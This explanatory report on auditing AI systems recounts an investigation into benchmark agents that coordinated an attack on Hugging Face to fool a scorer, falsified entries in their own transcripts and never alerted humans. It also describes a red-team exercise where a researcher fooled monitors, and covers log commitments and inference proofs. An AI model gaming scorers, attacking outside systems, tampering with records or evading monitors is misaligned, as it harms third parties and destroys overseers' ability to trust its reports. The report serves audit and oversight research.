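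The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had requested the last question. The table compares the scope with the five kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | What the investigators could address | What they could not |
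|---|---|---|
| 1. What the system did | The sequence of events and the agents' cooperation from 26 June to 13 July | Similar incidents in training since May, and attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| 2. What developers trained it to maximise | Nothing | How OpenAI trained HPIM, some of which it redacted |
| 3. What goal explains its behaviour | Why agents joined the attack | Whether the same goal explains other incidents |
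| 4. What its objective would reward it for doing | How the benchmark encouraged cheating | Whether training had rewarded similar behaviour |
| 5. What it would do in other conditions | Nothing | Whether the agents would have done something worse |

METR had asked for much more in a proposal it published the day before the agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thought a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, investigators could also retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether its behaviour changed. Wijk and colleagues got the interviews and, eventually, most of the transcripts.

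### Stealing answers or fooling the scorer

The investigators had AI systems label the reasons that 100 agents, all of which joined during the busiest hour for recruitment, gave in their transcripts. Almost all of them (97) wanted information about the scorer, the program that would mark their work, or access to it. This differs from the motive given in The Decoder's article, written before the investigators had reported, which states that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. But 89 also wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 66 wanted credentials or infrastructure that the group could share.

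When the AI analyst had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. They also note that an agent might want someone else's transcript to learn about the scorer, so the two groups are not clearly separate.

The agents already had a way to produce the correct flag for any exercise, and this is better evidence. They had worked it out within hours of setting up the message board. If they had only wanted the right answer, they could have submitted it and stopped. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and believed the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find records at Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked.

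A right answer usually satisfies the scorer, so ordinary records can't show whether an agent is trying to be right or to satisfy the scorer. In this case the two goals conflicted, because the agents had the right answer but mistakenly expected the scorer to reject it. In the CoinRun experiment, researchers had to separate two goals themselves by moving the coin.

It was a mistake because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not read transcripts. As far as the investigators could tell, an agent would have received full marks for submitting the flag it had worked out. The scoring rule therefore gave the agents an incentive to cheat but not to attack another company. An auditor who had only the scorer's code would not have predicted the attack, and could not have explained it afterwards without reading the agents' reasoning.

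The wish to pass doesn't fully explain even the agents' cooperation. They shared discoveries that brought them no clear benefit, and some ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own attempt. These sacrifices are weak evidence that the agents valued the group's success above their own, because many of the volunteers had already seen the flag and thought the scorer would fail them anyway. One agent with plenty of its budget left hesitated, then reasoned: "own utility maybe already near zero". An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. That might explain the cooperation, but the causes of the behaviour in training were outside the investigation's scope.

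### Checking whether transcripts were missing

These conclusions depend on which transcripts the investigators saw. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 and then, at their request, about 200 more. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in, which could easily miss agents that played a less obvious part in the attack.

On the second visit, the investigators tested the selection of transcripts against the message board. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the authors of only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts contained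 roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI had earlier told the investigators that assembling a complete set of transcripts would take substantial extra time, and they had agreed to continue with what they had and state the limitation. After the test, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had selected these with a simple search for agents that had used the message board during the incident. The investigators drew another 100 random messages and found the exact action that produced 93 of them, a likely author for six more, and nothing for the last one.

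With one miss in 100, the share of messages from missing agents could plausibly be as high as about 5%. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages. But they estimate that the set recorded a little over 90% of the activity, because many of the transcripts had gaps or ended early.

The larger set changed the investigators' account of events. They discovered only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified entries in their own transcripts. They had also taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the group's projects, but learned that it was the name of an agent and that a later agent of the same name had organised much of the work.

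This test takes little effort, and other auditors could use it wherever two separate records cover the same events. The regulator investigating the recommender could ask a random sample of viewers for their viewing histories and check how many sessions appear in the company's logs. The test can't find events missing from both records. In the Hugging Face case, the search that selected the transcripts and the test of their completeness would both have missed an agent that joined the attack without using the message board. The investigators did find agents communicating elsewhere, though they think those messages were a small minority of the relevant ones.

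### Falsified entries and unreliable analysts

A complete set of transcripts can still be inaccurate. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries the agents had falsified. Every case the investigators noticed was a small, obvious experiment. They could not rule out more careful falsification, because it would have been harder to spot and their automated search missed some cases they found by other means.

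They also had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted, although they noticed nothing to contradict it. Technical proof that nobody had altered a log would be stronger evidence than a company's statement. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

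Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), far too much for three people to read in six days. So copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading, and the investigators checked samples of their work.

Sol was not a good analyst. One copy overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy to review the episode, it suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem.

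Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. This is less of a risk for the finding that agents were interested in fooling the scorer, because a biased reader would be more likely to play down deception than to invent that motive, and the motive fits what the agents did. The risk is greater for the conclusion that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, which rests on Sol's failure to find clear examples. The same problem affects the search for agents that thought of alerting a human to the cheating or the attack. That search found between three and six such agents, none of which alerted a human.

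### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. The reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects the considerations that led to the model's decision. If it isn't faithful, an investigator may quote an explanation that had little to do with the behaviour.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to exam questions. Whenever a model changed its answer to match a hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in that of DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, they trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring made cheating easy. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most settings their reasoning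 mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

A model can easily use a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything down. When METR repeated the hint experiment later in 2025 with hints that took some work to decode, the models' reasoning almost always showed how they had used them. Breaking into a company over several days takes far more working out than an exam question, so the agents had to write down much of their planning. Their stated reasons are therefore more credible than one might expect from the 25% figure.

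Training can also make reasoning less informative. Researchers at OpenAI showed in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about cheating can learn to cheat without writing about it. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning. They searched for agents that planned to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, although at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with other parts of their transcripts. Anthropic, by contrast, has exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot", according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Before relying on a model's written reasoning, an auditor should therefore ask how the company trained it.

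The trends that Taylor and colleagues described in 2026 suggest that investigators will learn less from transcripts of newer models. If a model can plan an attack without writing the plan down, its transcripts would still show what it did but would contain much less about why.

Oversight of running systems also depends on written plans. In an exercise in early 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, but this holds only as long as models need notes and monitors can read them.

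Reasoning that states a motive is much better evidence than reasoning that omits one. The Hugging Face agents wrote at length about fooling the scorer and acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. They had no obvious reason to invent this. They wrote almost nothing about deceiving humans, which could mean that they had no such aim or that they had no need to write about it.

### Objections to the OpenAI investigation

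Critics thought the investigation was much too small and too narrow. The dates, which OpenAI chose, excluded both the earlier incidents in training and the later period in which agents took over more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The earliest transcript that the investigators saw, from 26 June, already shows an agent discovering a message board that other agents had set up. Some critics argued that the investigators could not explain the cooperation if they could not see how it began, and that they should have demanded more access or withdrawn. Others objected that a report cannot be independent if the company under investigation can redact it and decides whether to invite the investigators again.

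The investigators reply that they never claimed to have found the cause of the behaviour, which was outside the agreed scope. They also credit OpenAI with inviting them back twice and giving them broader data, which it had no obligation to do. They accept the criticism of their use of Sol but argue that they could not have done an investigation of this size in the time available without AI analysts. They could still have had another company's model repeat some of the most important searches, if OpenAI had allowed it. Agreement between two unrelated models would have made a shared bias less likely.

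Wijk and colleagues concede part of the objection about independence. In a footnote, they write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning (their private report had over 100) and commented on structure, emphasis and tone. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark.

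If they had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of the agents' behaviour. The investigation corrected the likely motive and established how much of the record it rested on, and neither result requires the missing months. The critics have a stronger case about prevention, because nobody can judge from these transcripts whether OpenAI's changes to its training will stop the next group of agents from behaving similarly. The investigation also didn't cover OpenAI's planned remedies.

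### From reviewing reports to working inside

METR began its work at Anthropic by reviewing the company's own risk assessments. For an October 2025 review, it had unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). For another in March 2026, it also received a non-public version of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In May, it published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). The second version accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to its public text.

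The closest precedent for deeper access is the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. The report, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some involving fabricated results or attempts to hide what they had done.

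It also had a short statement at the top that no company had redacted anything important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR has used similar statements since, including in the Hugging Face report. A reader who trusts METR then knows whether the missing evidence matters without seeing it.

On 20 October, METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's August risk report that covers misalignment in high-stakes settings. A model is *misaligned* if it pursues goals its developers did not intend, so the review's subject is close to that of an audit of objectives.

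But a risk assessment also depends on what a model can do. If a model is safe only because it cannot do serious damage, its safety is no evidence about its goals, and a finding of low risk may not hold for the next model.

### The terms of employee-like access

Five days before METR published that review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Outsiders who work inside a company on such terms are called *embedded evaluators*. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. An evaluator can examine that material and publish conclusions about it.

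EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-member METR team has company equipment and workspace. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) describes more of the terms. The team has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

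An evaluator working inside the company with access to its internal tools can come across evidence that nobody thought to mention. The earlier reviewers had to know what to ask for, and the company decided which documents answered their questions. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood could request datasets but had no direct access to OpenAI's data, and they didn't get a nearly complete set until their third visit.

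An embedded evaluator still can't observe everything that the company's models affect. They can examine logs from real use and run models that outsiders can't query, but they are no better able than Anthropic's own staff to see what happens to a user after the conversation ends. In the case of the regulator's recommender, an embedded evaluator could find the records of past experiments and ask for a new one, but the new experiment would still have to run on real viewers to show whether their tastes change.

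### What readers of the November assessment could check

The most detailed published result of METR's access to Anthropic concerns the speed of the company's research, not the goals of its models, but it shows what deep access can add and how much of the evidence readers may never see. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. That is about 140 working days, compared with 18 on the premises for the three Hugging Face investigators. The METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

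METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the estimate was to two.

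The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats faster progress as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have made a strong case for that.

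Readers of the November assessment faced a similar problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that this evidence could help other developers speed up their work. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing secrets.

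Readers can see how much the result depends on METR's choices in the part of the analysis that remained public. The growth in scores on Anthropic's version of a benchmark index gives a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. Given this range, a sceptical reader can prefer a lower figure than METR's.

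Nobody outside can do the same with the redacted evidence. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, because an honest evaluator could misread ambiguous evidence and no other expert could notice. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the October announcement that an evaluator's expertise and the ability to repeat its tests matter alongside access.

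A second evaluator with the same access would be one remedy. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. If two teams independently examined the redacted evidence and published their conclusions, readers would learn how much those conclusions depend on who interprets the evidence.

The assessment also states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, much more than the narrow categories in the October terms. METR had started this work in August, so an earlier agreement may have applied. Until METR publishes a major assessment under the October terms, there is little evidence of how much they will protect.

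### METR's independence

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. The essay appeared on 16 September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

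The charge that METR is too close to AI companies relies partly on METR's own disclosures. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that financial auditors face stricter rules, under which an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's conditions for independence require, among other things, that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally, but an evaluator could meet both conditions and still be reluctant to embarrass friends.

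METR's published findings are some evidence against the idea that it protects Anthropic. An evaluator protecting the company would be unlikely to suggest that its models might already have crossed a warning threshold, or to tell readers that the company had redacted most of the key evidence. But in its review of the risks from automated research, METR agreed that the risk was low, which is the conclusion that matters most to Anthropic. A harder test of METR's independence will come when it thinks the risk is high and Anthropic wants to release a model anyway.

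METR's staffing may improve. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly for risk assessments and incident investigations. Money solves only part of the problem, because people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them often come from the companies that build them, or know people there.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which resolve part of the objection about authority. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval and can criticise a redaction in public, so it is harder for the company to hide an unwelcome finding. The comparison with banks still fails on the point Gyges considers essential, because a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave, whereas Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could end the arrangement. METR cannot insist on staying unless a law gives evaluators a right of access.

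## Checking that records and weights belong to the deployed system

Most auditors receive files from the company and never work inside it. Their conclusions hold only if the logs are complete, the sample is fair and the weights are the ones in use. Even the Hugging Face investigators, who worked on OpenAI's premises, relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts. Cryptography and secure hardware can replace some of this trust with checks that a dishonest company would fail.

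### Complete logs

A log can be incomplete even if no one has tampered with it. Logging software may keep only one session in ten to save space, lose entries when servers are busy, or delete everything older than ninety days. A company can also remove embarrassing entries before handing over the log, and AI agents can falsify their own records, as some did in the Hugging Face attack.

A *cryptographic commitment* lets an auditor detect later changes to a file. The company runs the file through a *hash function*, a public calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number, called a fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. If the company publishes the fingerprint on 1 March and hands over the file in September, the auditor can repeat the calculation, and a match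 shows that the file hasn't changed since 1 March. Adding random characters to the file before hashing stops outsiders from testing guesses about its contents.

The company can compute a fingerprint of each log entry, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one remains. If it publishes that final fingerprint, any later change to an entry can be detected. To show that an entry belongs to a log of a million, the company reveals the entry and 20 other fingerprints, so the auditor doesn't need to see other users' private histories.

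A company that publishes a fingerprint of its log every night can't rewrite last month's entries when an investigation begins. But it can still leave out an entry before publishing that night's fingerprint, and the fingerprint doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. To find events that never entered the log, the auditor still needs to compare it with viewers' own histories.

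### Why the auditor should draw the sample

If 1 record in 1,000 shows the behaviour the regulator is looking for, a random sample of 3,000 records has about a 95% chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). This doesn't hold if the company chooses the sample, because a log of a million records would contain 999,000 without the behaviour, and the company could choose only from those. An honest company can also select records badly, as OpenAI's early searches for the Hugging Face transcripts showed.

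The company should commit to the whole log before the auditor draws random entry numbers, and should reveal the chosen entries only after the draw. If the company knew the numbers before it committed, it could clean up just those entries. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) uses a further safeguard, private information retrieval, which lets an auditor fetch entries from a committed database without the provider learning which ones.

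The 95% figure assumes that the auditor draws each record separately. Suppose the behaviour affects every session of one viewer in 1,000. A regulator who takes 100 sessions from each of 30 random viewers also has 3,000 records, but the chance that any of the 30 viewers is affected is only 3%. The auditor must also recognise the behaviour. If an AI grader misses half the examples, the chance of detecting the behaviour in 3,000 separately drawn records falls from 95% to 78%.

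### Proving which model gave an answer

A company can supply genuine weights that it no longer uses, or uses for only some customers. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as sending requests to a smaller model at busy times, storing weights less precisely or skipping layers. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside evaluator can't confirm that the model it tested is the one being served. Statistical detection is a weak remedy, since Goyal and colleagues' probes could not detect substituted answers at all from predictions alone.

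A commitment solves half the problem. The auditor checks that the weights it examined match a published fingerprint, and the company then has to show that weights with that fingerprint produce the answers customers receive. It can do this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a checker that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. For a model with secret weights, the proof works roughly as follows:

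1. The company publishes the fingerprint of the weights and a set of equations that describe how the model turns an input into an output.
2. It runs the model on input X, gets output Y, and commits to the intermediate results.
3. It hashes those commitments to get random-looking numbers, called challenges, which it could not have predicted before committing.
4. It uses the challenges to compute a short proof. The checker tests whether the proof is consistent with the equations, the fingerprint, X and Y.

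Checking a calculation with random challenges takes much less computation than repeating it. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the company claims that the product of tables A and B is C, and each table has 5,000 rows and columns. Recomputing C in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of 5,000 numbers, r, and test whether A(Br) = Cr, which takes 75 million. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate versions of this idea, in which the checker never needs the tables.

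### What current proofs cover and cost

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype for such proofs. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes another system, which covers more of each reply but doesn't hide the weights. In the table, FlashProve's speed and costs come from Pogorelec, while Sable's figures and the descriptions of what each proof covers come from Solberg.

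| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second for a 4,096-token request |
| Computing time compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
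| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on a CPU | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |

Sable is suitable for auditing models whose weights are public. If a company used it for a model whose weights are secret, someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct all the weights.

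The time needed to prove which model produced an output has fallen quickly. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve averages about 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens. It reaches that speed by proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. As recently as February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) cited work from 2024 in describing the best proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model.

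Proving every reply would still take too much computation, but an auditor can ask for proofs of a random sample. The company first commits to all its requests and replies, then the auditor draws 3,000 and the company proves those. At FlashProve's speed, 3,000 full-length requests would take one GPU just under eight hours. If 1 reply in 1,000 came from another model, the sample would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one such reply.

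Choosing the requests afterwards also prevents the company from using the audited model only for tests. *NanoZK* (2026), which describes another proof system, points out that the company still sees every prompt, so it might recognise an auditor's query. But it can't know in advance which ordinary replies it will have to prove.

The auditor has to check what a proof covers before relying on it. By default, FlashProve shows that the claimed token is the committed model's most likely next token after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random choices between tokens, and if the company cuts off the end of a reply, the rest still passes as a shorter reply.

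An honest company could also fail the check. Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, while companies normally serve models with decimal arithmetic, whose rounding can differ. On two sets of text, FlashProve's version ranked a different token as most likely than the 16-bit model did at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. For Sable, the figure was 13.7% on its own test. The company can avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number version to customers, though that version is somewhat less accurate. Otherwise, an auditor can't treat every failed proof as evidence of substitution.

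Song proposes leaving the served model unchanged and checking random blocks of its calculation, allowing for rounding. This approach results in a large tolerance, and at the default settings a provider could skip almost half of the calculation in every reply and still pass. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would raise the number of checked blocks and tokens from 315 to 2,073 and make proofs require about 6.6 times as much computation. At the default tolerance, but with weaker security settings that need only 153 checks, one proof for a very small model of 0.6 billion parameters still took 450 seconds of GPU time.

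Software errors are another risk. Anthropic's collaborators used Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. The release includes a fast checker and a slow one written in Lean, and the two agreed on every test proof. An auditor preparing a legal case would have time to use the slow one.

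### Attestation by secure hardware

*Hardware attestation* avoids the extra computation needed to prove the calculation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the server starts, the secure hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, which can include the weights, and signs it with the key. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the fingerprint with that of the audited version. If both checks pass, a chip with a genuine key reported loading the audited version. The auditor can link a particular reply to that software only if the software also signs its replies.

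The auditor must therefore trust the manufacturer. Song objects that the guarantee depends on the manufacturer's keys and internal software, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side effects such as its power use. Attestation also works only on certain GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. It is available now, but according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's guarantee for its H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious gap in an audit because the company under suspicion often has the chips in its own building.

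An auditor could ask an independent data centre to house the servers, or inspect and seal them itself. It could also require cryptographic proofs for a small random sample of replies from the attested machines. Those proofs don't rely on the chip's protection, so a company that had broken it would still have to produce valid ones.

### Prompts and tools outside the proof

A language model's reply also depends on text the user may never see, such as the company's instructions, search results and other tool outputs. In Solberg's system, the checker must have the full input. If the company adds a hidden instruction, the proof covers a different input and the checker rejects the proof. This protects the auditor but forces the company to disclose its instructions. Song instead has the company commit to its hidden prompts and prove that it used them, without revealing them to customers. An auditor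 with permission could read the committed prompts once and then rely on the proofs.

Neither approach shows that a tool returned true information. If a search tool supplied an invented web page, the company could still prove that the model produced its answer from that page. The tool's operator could sign its outputs, which would show where they came from but not whether they were accurate. For the regulator's recommender, a proof would show that a certain viewing history produces a certain list of videos, but not that any viewer had that history.

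### Checking the training record

A company's training code and data are evidence of its training objective only if they produced the weights in use. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the company give the auditor a training transcript, made up of the data, the code, the settings and the weights saved at regular points. The auditor repeats a few stretches of the training and checks whether each leads from one saved set of weights to roughly the next. The match can't be exact because small hardware differences change the result. The auditor doesn't repeat the whole training because a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined.

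Choi and colleagues add a cheaper test for all the other stretches. They found that a model fits a piece of data unusually well just after training on it. If W is a set of saved weights and d a piece of training data, they measure this by

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen data − loss on d,

where *loss* is a measure of the model's error. M should jump between the saved weights before and after the stretch that contained d. If the company trained on something else and invented the record, the jump will usually be missing.

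The auditor can also use the jumps to estimate the largest share of the claimed data that the company could have skipped. Suppose the auditor picks a threshold that only 10% of unseen items fall below, and 4.4% of the claimed training items fall below it as well. About 10% of any skipped items should fall below it too, because the model never trained on them. Even if all the claimed items below the threshold were skipped ones, the company skipped at most about 44% of the claimed data (4.4% divided by 10%).

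A dishonest company could also fake a transcript by choosing starting weights close to the final ones, or by designing data that steers training towards them. Choi and colleagues therefore require the company to fix the random starting weights and the order of the data in a way the auditor can check. This rule would also help when a developer trains first on private data and then on approved data, but shows only the second part, a trick that *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes.

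In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia language models, the combined tests caught all the known attacks on earlier schemes and could add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. But they have no mathematical guarantee, and they will almost certainly miss a false record that differs from the real one in only a few items. This is a serious weakness in an audit for a hidden goal, because the documents that reveal the goal may be a tiny share of the data. The auditor must also see the company's data and weights.

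*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, a system that lets a company be audited without disclosing its training data or weights, but only for small models. The company commits to its data, uses public random numbers to fix the order of the data, and proves every training step. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data and weights, and the company returns the result with a proof.

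The audits were tested on a small recommender trained on about 900,000 film ratings. The check for whether the system was suppressing an item estimated that item's rank from a random sample of other items. It cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one within 1 point. An audit that trained the recommender twice, to measure the effect of changing its inputs or settings, cost $8,456. A regulator could use a similar retraining audit to compare a recommender trained on minutes watched that night with one trained on thirty days of viewing.

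ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against harmful material in the training data. The faster systems of 2026, FlashProve and Sable, only produce proofs about running a finished model, so they don't replace ZKAudit for checking training. For large models, rerunning selected parts of training therefore looks more practical than proving all of it.

### What a verified record shows about the objective

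A proof that model M gave answer Y to input X is evidence of what the system did, but not of M's objective. Anthropic could have supplied a valid proof for every answer from its model with the planted objective, including recommendations of chocolate omelettes, without revealing that objective. The proof is useful because it connects an audit to the deployed system, so if an auditor finds a hidden goal in the weights, the company can't dismiss the finding by saying that customers used a different model.

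Similarly, a verified training record supports a claim about the training objective but not about the learned one. A perfect record of the CoinRun training would show that the researchers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, even though the agent learned to move right instead. A record of one run also leaves out how the company selected between versions. To check that selection, an auditor would need the company to commit to every run when it starts and to provide the records of its launch decisions.

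## The access that audit frameworks, laws and bills assume

METR could examine Anthropic's records because Anthropic gave it access. Auditors the developer hasn't invited depend on professional standards and laws. Most of these provide for access to a model, its documents or the people who built it, but few provide for tests on the people who use it.

### The dispute over black-box access

In 2021, while lobbying the EU on its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Their main objection is that a system has far too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and tends to miss unusual failures. An auditor who can only query a chatbot also can't tell whether it never gives dangerous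 answers because the model is safe or because a filter hides them. And a company that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. The same queries work on any company's product, whatever is inside it, and still work after the company replaces the model. They are also easy to repeat and don't expose code or data. Cen and Alur add that an auditor can definitively attribute an answer to the system, while other evidence is less conclusive. This attribution holds only if the company answers honestly, since it could return the result for a different input, as in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues.

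Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that queries are sometimes not enough. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits can't reveal developers' intentions or show whether the developers followed good practice. But they think full access to the training pipeline is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to cover many systems can't be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit calls for more scrutiny.

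Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much more access to grant. The law sets a presumption, such as that the company complies, and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. The auditor chooses a threshold that limits how often the test may wrongly find against a compliant company, and can then work out statistically what evidence is needed.

Suppose a company says that a new account that has watched one dieting clip has a 5% chance of being offered another one next, and the regulator suspects it is 10%. The regulator can test the company's figure without the weights by collecting one recommendation from each of about 220 test accounts, if it accepts a 5% chance of wrongly accusing the company and a 10% chance of missing a true rate of 10%.

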